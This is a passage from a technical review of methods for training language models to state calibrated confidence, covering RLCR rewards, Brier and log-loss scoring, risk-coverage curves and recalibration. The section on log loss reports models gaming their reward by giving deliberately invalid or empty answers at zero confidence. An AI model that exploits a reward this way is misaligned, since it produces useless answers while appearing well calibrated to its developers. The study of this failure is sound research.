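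*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes the connection with thresholds exact. Suppose a system releases an answer when $q \ge t$. A released answer scores $1-t$ if right and $-t$ if wrong, and a withheld answer scores 0. This is the benchmark rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, with the credit for abstaining subtracted from every score. Doubling the score and adding it up over all thresholds gives the RLCR reward:

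$$2\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[q \ge t]\,(c-t)\,dt = 2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = 2cq - q^2.$$

RLCR thus gives equal weight during training to every confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A hospital that releases only answers with confidence above 0.9 uses a small part of that range.

### Log loss can make a wrong answer pay

The Brier score is one of several proper scoring rules, and not all of them can take its place here. Log loss charges $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If it replaces the Brier penalty, a calibrated answer has an expected reward of

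$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

A larger bonus for correctness lowers this cut-off but never removes it. Damani and colleagues prove the general condition. Let $S(p,1)$ be the penalty for a right answer at confidence $p$, $S(p,0)$ the penalty for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ the bonus for being right. The reward favours the likeliest answer only if

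$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

For the Brier score the difference is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1. For log loss it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

They tested this on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With log loss, the model chose the invalid answer almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of 0%. With the Brier penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, though, the log-loss model reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR's. Whether a model exploits the flaw in the log-loss reward therefore depends on the task.

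The Brier penalty also fails without the correctness term. When Damani and colleagues continued training an RLVR-trained model with the penalty alone, the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

### Results on the training subjects

The main experiments used the same Qwen2.5-7B base model, HotpotQA questions and mathematics problems as the RLVR runs. RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR, scoring 62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA, where the margin of error was about three points, and 72.7% against 72.9% on mathematics.

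Damani and colleagues also tried to get a better confidence out of the RLVR model without retraining it. The strongest of these baselines was a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that read each question and solution and predicted whether the answer was right. It requires training and running two large models. They also tried a linear probe and the average probability of the answer's tokens. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE:

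| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar, after HotpotQA | Mathematics | Unfamiliar, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, written | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| RLVR, token probability | 0.72 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.43 |
| RLVR, probe | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.30 |
| RLVR, classifier | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.24 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
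| RLCR, written | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

RLCR clearly fixed calibration on HotpotQA, but its advantage in ranking answers is less certain. The RLVR model's token probabilities ranked them about as well, with an AUROC of 0.72 against RLCR's 0.69. On mathematics, the classifier and RLCR had the same ECE, but the classifier ranked answers much better. For someone who only needs to set a threshold, RLCR offered no clear gain over the best alternative on either training subject.

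RLCR's advantage over RLVR was greater when evidence was missing. The main HotpotQA test supplies both of the paragraphs needed for each answer. In a smaller test that removed one or both of them from two thirds of the questions, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08, while RLVR's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.54. Missing paragraphs probably give the model a visible reason to lower its confidence, which a difficult algebra problem does not.

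RLCR also improved calibration in two other models trained on HotpotQA, but it improved ranking much less. AUROC rose from 0.51 under RLVR to 0.58 under RLCR in OLMo-2-7B, and from 0.53 to 0.58 in Qwen3-8B.

### How much does the written analysis help?

RLCR changes both the reward and the form of the response, so either could explain the improvement in calibration. Damani and colleagues separated the two effects by telling the trained RLCR model to skip its analysis. ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.34 of an RLVR model prompted to write an analysis. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Without the analysis, responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113, close to RLVR's 92, and accuracy barely changed.

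The content of the analysis can still matter. On mathematics it tended to be generic, so the researchers added a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They took 500 solutions from the base model, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write a specific critique of each, and trained the base model on the solutions and critiques together. With the warm-up, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, compared with 0.67 without it and 0.78 for the classifier.

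But accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 43.8% with the warm-up, compared with 50.9% without it. When the researchers read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. They had first suspected that it had forgotten what it knew. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers in non-mathematical answers raised accuracy to 49.8%, but it also lowered AUROC on unfamiliar subjects from 0.66 to 0.62, reversing some of the improvement in confidence estimates.

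### Unfamiliar questions and contradictory answers

RLCR's clearest advantage in the table is on unfamiliar datasets. The classifier was trained to judge HotpotQA answers and was much worse at judging answers from other datasets, while RLCR's AUROC hardly changed. Damani and colleagues suggest that the RLCR model benefits from using the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. They also note that its confidence has to adjust as its accuracy improves during training. They did not test these explanations separately.

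An average ECE of 0.21 is still high, and it combines overconfidence on some datasets with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA, the HotpotQA model got 12% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.34, so it was far too confident. On CommonsenseQA it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30, so its confidence was mostly too low. RLVR's ECE on CommonsenseQA was only 0.09, because near-certainty is close to accurate on an easy test. RLCR still ranked the answers better there, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

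A model's confidence in one answer can also be inconsistent with its confidence in another. If a question has one correct answer, the confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues tested this by sampling several responses to each question, averaging the confidence for each distinct answer, and adding up the averages. For the model trained for calibration, the sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so it could be highly confident in whichever of several incompatible answers it produced. The RLVR model's sums were further from 1.

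One response to this problem is to make the model consider several answers together. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write $K$ different answers with a confidence for each. The reward counts the correct answers and subtracts the average Brier penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2.$$

When only one answer can be right, the model also loses a separate reward for following the required format if its confidences add up to more than 1. In one example, the confidences for a patient who is coughing up blood are 0.40 for tuberculosis, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.30 for bronchitis.

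With three answers per question, the method had mixed effects on the first answer, the one a user would normally see:

| Test | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, three answers | ECE, RLCR | ECE, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On HotpotQA, the model's confidences in its three answers tended to add up to 1, even though the correct answer was among them less than 30% of the time. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency the model already had, which reinforcement learning did not remove. The model loses its format reward if the confidences add up to more than 1. This discourages the most obvious contradictions, but it does not train the model to leave the right amount of probability for answers outside the list.

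### Does calibration cost accuracy?

The proof for RLCR applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the rewards for correctness and calibration conflict during training. If confidence is too high overall but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, making confident responses less likely also makes correct responses less likely. Their derivation considers only the change in confidence. For an overconfident model, getting more answers right also reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the two goals need not conflict at every step.

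When Ma and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen3-8B, it scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for a model trained only for correct answers and asked to state its confidence. On AIME 2025, RLCR scored 24.1% and the other model 28.3%. But RLCR was more accurate on three easier sets of mathematics problems, and over all five sets the difference was under one point. In programming, accuracy also fell more on the two hard tests than on the easy one. The weak incentive that $p^2$ gives on hard questions could explain this pattern, but Ma and colleagues did not test this, and each AIME set has only 30 problems.

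DCPO rewards reasoning and confidence separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens receive one based only on how close the confidence is to a target. On AIME 2024, DCPO scored 41.6%, and its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for RLCR.

Other comparisons show that whether RLCR reduces accuracy, and by how much, depends on the model and the questions. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that RLCR lost about two points on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and less than one with Qwen3-8B, but more than seven with a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found RLCR slightly more accurate than RLVR on eight sets of mathematics problems, at 65.3% against 64.2%.

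### When confidence is slow to move

A model can only learn from the confidences it writes during training. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three open models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. They then proved that the push on each possible confidence value is proportional to how often the model already writes it. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing value $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward over all values, the gradient for that value's raw score is

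$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the rest. Training then pushes the model towards 0.3 about 25 times more weakly than if it wrote the two values equally often. In a group of eight rollouts, 0.3 will usually not appear at all.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model shifted between a few high confidence values without learning to give the lower ones to answers that were more likely to be wrong. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward did not change the confidence of Qwen3-14B in runs the paper describes as lightly tuned. After 437 training steps, average confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The RLCR models of Damani and colleagues did come to use the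 whole range of confidence, so high initial confidence does not always persist.

Wang and colleagues address this with a supervised training stage called CalibSFT. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the share of correct responses and its own correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one. Training then uses equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low confidences become common. The model learns confidence from all of these responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

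Starting RLCR from this model reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. The supervised stage alone improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Although AUROC stayed flat during training, ordinary RLCR still ranked answers on the mathematics tests better than RLVR, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.73.

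### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC keeps the RLCR reward and adds a second number, the model's confidence $r$ that its reasoning is sound. It subtracts a further penalty:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} 0.4\,(q - r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.15\,r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The two confidences should agree after a right answer, and the confidence in the reasoning should be low after a wrong one. The penalty shifts the best stated confidence slightly, for example from 0.5 to about 0.47 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

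Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on six unfamiliar sets of questions:

| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration improved but ranking did not. For Qwen3-8B, both improved, but AURC on the unfamiliar questions fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. RLCR had already made most of the improvement over RLVR, whose AURC was 0.44. RL-ARC cut AURC more on mathematics, from 0.20 to 0.16.

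Lee and Lee also shuffled the Qwen2.5-7B model's confidences at random among its answers, to check whether its lower ECE came only from spreading its confidence more widely. Shuffling raised ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.16 to 0.19, so they conclude that the wider spread cannot explain the whole gain. But the shuffled scores contain no information about which answers are right, and their ECE was still slightly lower than the 0.20 for RLCR's unshuffled scores.

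In separate tests of the two parts of the penalty, the part for wrong answers accounted for the lower ECE. That part does not contain $q$, so it probably works indirectly, by making the model write lower numbers in general. The part for right answers left ECE about the same and slightly improved accuracy and AUROC.

### A smoother target for confidence

Correctness is a noisy signal for calibration because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is labelled 1 or 0 rather than 0.7. DCPO and CalibSFT smooth the label by averaging over several responses to the same question. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha et al., 2026) uses the spread of the answers instead.

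One study sampled several answers to each training question, represented each answer as a vector that captures its meaning, and calculated an entropy that is high when the vectors are far apart. A logistic curve, fitted to questions with known answers, converted this entropy into a probability that the answer was wrong. The study then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state that probability after some reasoning. The sampling is needed only to prepare the training data, so the finished model gives its estimate in one response.

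The researchers kept the answers fixed and trained only the judgement of them. The model therefore could not improve its score by answering badly, and a Brier reward needed no correctness term. They trained a second model with such a reward for comparison. All the models answered factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the subjects used in training, and unfamiliar problems from GSM8K:

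| Model | Factual AUROC | Factual ECE | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.519 | 0.420 | 0.538 | 0.322 |
| Untrained, prompted to reason | 0.662 | 0.342 | 0.622 | 0.223 |
| Brier reward | 0.834 | 0.157 | 0.669 | 0.333 |
| Entropy target | 0.815 | 0.072 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

The plain Brier reward raised AUROC on factual questions from 0.519 to 0.834. Prompting the model to reason accounts for almost half of that increase and the reward for the rest, so calibration rewards can substantially improve ranking. The model trained with the entropy target ranked answers no better than the Brier model, but it was much better calibrated, especially on GSM8K, where the Brier model was as badly calibrated as the untrained one.

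Damani and colleagues obtained a very different result from a similar experiment. They started with their RLVR model and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached just 0.53. They suspect that RLVR had left the model's responses too uniform for further training to work well. The entropy study started with a model that had not had that RLVR training, and its questions relied on memory rather than supplied paragraphs. Either difference could explain the gap, and neither study tested them separately.

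## Why does neither correctness nor calibration guarantee a good risk-coverage curve?

Accuracy fixes only one point on the risk-coverage curve, the error rate at full coverage. The order of the confidence scores determines the rest, and calibration constrains that order only loosely. A model that is both accurate and calibrated can therefore have the same error rate at half coverage as at full coverage.

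### How much accuracy leaves open

Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right, and its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. As long as coverage $c$ is at most $a$, the system releases only right answers and selective risk is zero. After that it has run out of right answers, so a share $c-a$ of all the questions gets a wrong answer, and the risk is $(c-a)/c = 1 - a/c$. The area under this ideal curve is

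$$\int_a^1 \left(1 - \frac{a}{c}\right) dc = 1 - a + a\ln a.$$

Geifman and colleagues derived the same value in terms of the error rate. For their network, which got about 29% of 10,000 photographs wrong, the integral gives 0.04800 and the exact sum gives 0.04802. The integral is less accurate when there are very few answers. For the earlier example of five answers, three of them right, it gives 0.09, while the true minimum is 0.13.

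At 70% accuracy, the AURC is 0.05 for an ideal ranking of the answers, 0.30 in expectation for a random ranking, and 0.66 for a ranking that puts every wrong answer first.

| Accuracy | Ideal order | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Training that raised accuracy from 70% to 90% but replaced an ideal order with a random one would double AURC, from 0.05 to 0.10.

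In practice, ranking answers by a model's confidence can be worse than ranking them at random. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give correct answers in mathematics, then tested it on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy was 44% on the most confident tenth of its answers and 52% on the most confident half, so including less confident answers raised accuracy. Before training, the figures were 65% and 59%. AURC worsened from 0.40 to 0.50.

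Good ranking can't make up for low accuracy either. If a model gets a fraction $a$ of all its answers right, then at any coverage $c$ above $a$, at most $a/c$ of the released answers can be right. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) applies this limit to language models on rare diseases. Qwen-32B ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.90 but got only about 4.3% of them right. At 10% coverage, even a perfect ranking would make at most 43% of the released answers right, so no threshold could reach 50% at that coverage. For three stronger configurations, which got between 15.8% and 22.4% right, the limit did not rule out any target at 10% coverage.

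Higher accuracy can also make a model look better at ranking than it is. For a random order, excess AURC (the amount above the ideal value) averages

$$(1-a) - (1 - a + a\ln a) = -a\ln a,$$

which is 0.25 at 70% accuracy but only 0.09 at 90%. Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found a smaller excess AURC for the larger model. The last two columns below compare their results with a random order:

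| Model and test | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |

Both models have about 65% less excess AURC than a random ordering of their answers would give. The larger model gets more answers right, but by this measure it is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

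### A calibrated score that cannot rank

Now suppose that a model answers two groups of questions of equal size. It gets 90% right in group A and 50% right in group B, so its overall accuracy is 70%. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence, with ties broken at random:

| Confidence in A | Confidence in B | ECE | Brier score | Risk at half coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 30% | 0.30 |
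| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.285 | 0.289 | 10% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 10% | 0.16 |

The constant score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for both groups. At half coverage the system therefore releases a random half of the answers, and 30% of them are wrong. The scores of 0.99 and 0.98 are badly overconfident, but they rank group A first, so only 10% of the answers released at half coverage are wrong.

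The constant has a better ECE and Brier score than the overconfident scores. Its average RLCR reward, which equals accuracy minus the Brier score, is also higher (0.49 versus 0.41), even though its error rate at half coverage is three times as high.

The scores of 0.9 and 0.5 are at least as good as both alternatives on every measure, so calibration and selection do not conflict here. But a low ECE alone can't distinguish these scores from the useless constant. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this problem and reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score.

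### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score rewards calibration and discrimination together, and it is possible to separate the two. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, credit the decomposition to Murphy's work of 1973 and to later work by DeGroot and Fienberg. Group the answers by confidence. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with confidence $s_k$, and let $a_k$ be the accuracy among them. Then

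$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (s_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{fixed by accuracy}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}.$$

The calibration error, unlike ECE, squares the differences between confidence and accuracy. The middle term depends only on overall accuracy. The discrimination term, which forecasters call resolution, is large when accuracy varies widely across confidence levels.

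| Confidence in A and B | Calibration error | Fixed by accuracy | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.119 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.289 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The overconfident scores earn the full 0.04 for discrimination but lose 0.119 for poor calibration.

The discrimination term measures how well the scores separate the groups, regardless of which group they rank higher. If a model gave group A a confidence of 0.5 and group B a confidence of 0.9, discrimination would still be 0.04, but the system would release group B first and its risk at half coverage would be 50%. This mistake would appear in the Brier score as a calibration error of 0.16. A high discrimination term therefore shows that the scores contain information about correctness, but whether higher scores go with higher accuracy must be checked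 separately.

Scores with nearly the same ECE can differ greatly in discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's verbal confidence, an internal signal and a score based on behavioural consensus. Their ECEs were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.036 for verbal confidence, 0.037 for the internal signal and 0.043 for consensus, yet the consensus score had more than twice the discrimination of verbal confidence. Each signal's pooled figures come from a different set of questions, which could explain part of the difference.

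### A true probability would also rank best

Calibration training still has the right target. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the answer to question $x$ is right, given everything the model can infer about the question and its own response. The expected risk of any set of released answers is the average of $1 - p(x)$ over that set. At a given coverage, releasing the answers with the highest $p(x)$ gives the lowest expected risk. A score equal to $p(x)$ is therefore calibrated and also gives the best curve that those answers allow. This score is the optimum of the RLCR reward.

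Calibration alone is a much weaker requirement. It compares confidence with accuracy only among answers that share the same confidence, so the constant score of 0.7 is calibrated even though it differs from the accuracy of each group by 20 percentage points.

A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on some kinds of requests. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that sort requests into categories. In Portuguese, one model had an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. For the models without fine-tuning, the ECE of a typical group of requests was about three times the overall figure. Small samples tend to inflate ECE, which explains part of the difference, but an error of 0.312 still matters to anyone who uses the system for dates and times.

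Even if a perfect probability would solve both problems, it is hard to get close to one. RLCR training can stop well short of its optimum. In one experiment, for example, Wang and colleagues' model kept using a few high confidence values.

Scores can also be too coarse to represent $p(x)$. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites the limited precision of self-consistency as one reason to evaluate it by AUROC rather than calibration.

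When many answers have the same confidence score, the reported AURC depends on the code that computes it. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes problems in two existing programs. One gave tied answers separate positions, which added noise to the curve. The other let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach. This made the AURC too low for scores with many ties at the top, because much of their curve lies below that coverage. The paper's own program adds a point to the curve only where the confidence changes, and keeps the risk constant from the lowest reachable coverage down to zero. A constant score then correctly gets an AURC equal to the error rate.

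Some distinctions that matter for selection also have little effect on the reward. Suppose half of a set of answers have a 99% chance of being right and the other half have a 91% chance, for an average of 95%. A constant confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475. Using the true probabilities lowers the score to 0.0459, an improvement of only 0.0016. But a system that separates the two halves could cut its error rate from 5% to 1% at half coverage. If the chances were 70% and 30% instead, separating the halves would improve the Brier score by 0.04, or 25 times as much.

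This happens because the Brier reward weights all thresholds equally, and only those between 0.91 and 0.99 can separate the first pair of halves. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a different distribution of thresholds gives a reward resembling cross-entropy. A developer who knows which thresholds matter could in principle choose the weights accordingly. With perfect training, every strictly proper rule that also keeps the incentive for correct answers has its optimum at the true probability. But training is imperfect, so the weights affect which errors remain.

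In the two-group example, changing the scores from 0.99 and 0.98 to a constant 0.7 improves the Brier score by 0.079. Separating the groups then improves it by another 0.04. A model that learns only to lower its confidence can therefore get about two thirds of the possible improvement, but it loses the useful order of its original scores.

### The gap below the ideal curve

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a model falls short of the ideal at each coverage. They call the difference the selective classification gap:

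$$\Delta(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \mathrm{acc}(c),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(c)$ is the accuracy among the released answers. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the excess AURC.

In the two-group example, an ideal order would release only right answers at half coverage. With the constant score, 70% of the released answers are right, a gap of 30 percentage points from the ideal. With scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is 10 points, and no score can close it if nothing distinguishes one question in group A from another. The constant score's other 20 points are ranking error, the accuracy lost by releasing a random half of the answers instead of group A.

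The same split applies to the whole curve. Excess AURC is 0.25 for the constant score. It is still 0.11 for the scores of 0.9 and 0.5, which already rank the answers as well as the available information allows. So a positive excess AURC doesn't prove that a better confidence score exists.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

| Source | Meaning | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong | Cleaner or repeated labels |
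| Approximation error | The model is less accurate than the best possible classifier | A larger or better-trained model |
| Ranking error | The score releases the wrong answers | A score that uses more information |
| Statistical error | A finite test set gives an imprecise estimate | More test data |
| Optimisation and shift | Training fell short, or the questions changed after training | Better training, adaptation to the new questions |

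Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of these terms, but the sum can be much larger than the gap. For the constant score at half coverage, noise and approximation error together account for the 30% of released answers that are wrong, and ranking error adds another 20 points, for a total of 50 points when the gap is 30. They also acknowledge that the terms affect one another, because a more capable model often ranks better too. The list is more useful for finding causes than for dividing a measured gap among them.

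To show the effect of noise, they split MMLU by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller Gemma model, excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Accuracy probably also differed between the quarters, which would change excess AURC even if the ranking were equally good. For comparison, ranking answers at random gives an expected excess AURC of at most 0.37, whatever the accuracy.

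In another experiment, Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a classifier's internal features contain information about its mistakes that its confidence leaves out. They trained a small network on those features to predict the mistakes, and compared its squared error with that of the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of photographs, the small network gained hardly any advantage as training went on. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, it gained a large advantage over the maximum softmax probability but almost none over an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

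Better calibration alone can lower squared error, so this advantage does not prove that the ranking was poor. But on CIFAR-100, a large advantage remained even after temperature scaling, which corrects much of the overconfidence. Probes apply the same idea to language models. When a probe sharply reduced AURC in the tests by Eusebi and colleagues, it must have used information about correctness that the answer's probability did not express.

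### What recalibration can and cannot change

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) notes that a strictly increasing recalibration, however flexible, leaves AUROC and excess AURC unchanged. In the two-group example, changing scores of 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.98 to 0.5 would reduce ECE from 0.285 to 0, but the system would still release the same answers at half coverage. If the original scores had ranked group B first, no strictly increasing function could have corrected the order.

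Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it can reorder questions that have three or more options. Rabanser and Papernot give an example where the raw outputs are −2, −3 and −3 for one question and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. The confidence in the leading option is:

| Raw outputs | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

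At temperature 1, the question in the top row has one clearly most likely answer and two equally likely alternatives. In the bottom row, two answers are almost tied and the third is far less likely. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly. In the top row, both alternatives rise from 0.21 to 0.29. In the bottom row, only the least likely answer gains probability and the second loses a little, so the most likely answer loses less than its counterpart in the top row and ends with higher confidence.

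With only two options, confidence depends on the difference between their raw outputs, so dividing those outputs by a temperature cannot reverse the order of answers by confidence. Temperature scaling cannot reverse the order of written confidences either.

Studies disagree on whether such reversals help. Rabanser and Papernot cite one in which temperature scaling improved selection and another arguing that calibration can worsen it. They expect reversals to be rare because the raw outputs would have to match closely at some temperature. But two questions switch places whenever their confidences cross between the old temperature and the new one, which may not be so rare. Their experiments are stronger evidence that the effect is small. On the smaller Gemma model, as on image classifiers, temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the gap about the same. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies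 reduced both, because averaging their predictions changed the order of the questions.

Histogram binning can worsen the risk-coverage curve while improving calibration. It divides the confidence scale into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy of the answers there. With ten bins of equal width, 0.99 and 0.98 fall into the same bin, so both become 0.7. ECE falls from 0.285 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.289 to 0.21, but the risk at half coverage rises from 10% to 30%. Binning doesn't reverse the order of the scores here, but it makes them equal, so they can no longer be used to rank the answers.

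Rabanser and Papernot cite Le-Coz and colleagues, who found that histogram binning consistently lowered AUROC. So did vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling, two relatives of temperature scaling that adjust the categories separately. Anyone who wants to report binned probabilities can avoid this loss by using the original scores for selection.

### Disagreements in trained models

The HotpotQA results of Damani and colleagues closely resemble the two-group example, with token probability in the role of the overconfident scores:

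| Confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RLCR, written confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With an ECE of 0.36 at 63% accuracy, the token probabilities probably averaged about 0.99. The small differences between them were still quite informative about which answers were right.

The drop in Brier score from 0.36 for RLVR to 0.21 for RLCR greatly overstates how much better RLCR separates right answers from wrong ones. Giving every RLVR answer a confidence of 0.63 would have lowered the Brier score to 0.233, which is more than four fifths of the improvement, but the AUROC would have been 0.5 because the answers would not be ranked at all. On mathematics, the separate classifier ranked answers much better than RLCR, although their Brier scores were close, at 0.15 and 0.17.

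Luo and colleagues trained their own RLCR model on HotpotQA, starting from the same base model, and tested it on six unfamiliar datasets. Each cell below gives the value for the base model, then for RLCR:

| Test | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.01 → 0.40 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| GSM8K | 0.22 → 0.33 | 0.24 → 0.17 |
| TriviaQA | 0.37 → 0.09 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
| GPQA | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
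| MATH-500 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.86 → 0.88 |

Calibration and AURC both improved only on TriviaQA. On MATH-500, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, calibration improved greatly but AURC got worse. On GSM8K, AURC improved but calibration got worse. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose from almost zero to 0.40 while AURC did not change.

ECE rose on the two easiest tests and fell on the four harder ones. We would expect this if training had lowered the model's confidence on every kind of question, because low confidence is about right for hard questions but too low for easy ones. Such a shift can change ECE a lot without helping the system choose which answers to release.

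AURC also depends on accuracy, so the table alone doesn't show that ranking changed. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy among the most confident half of the answers rose from 74% to 84%, and some of that gain may have come from solving more problems. On GPQA, however, the order was clearly at fault:

| Model on GPQA | Most confident 10% | Most confident 25% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 53.3% | 49.1% | 44.2% |
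| RLCR | 24.4% | 32.1% | 37.9% |

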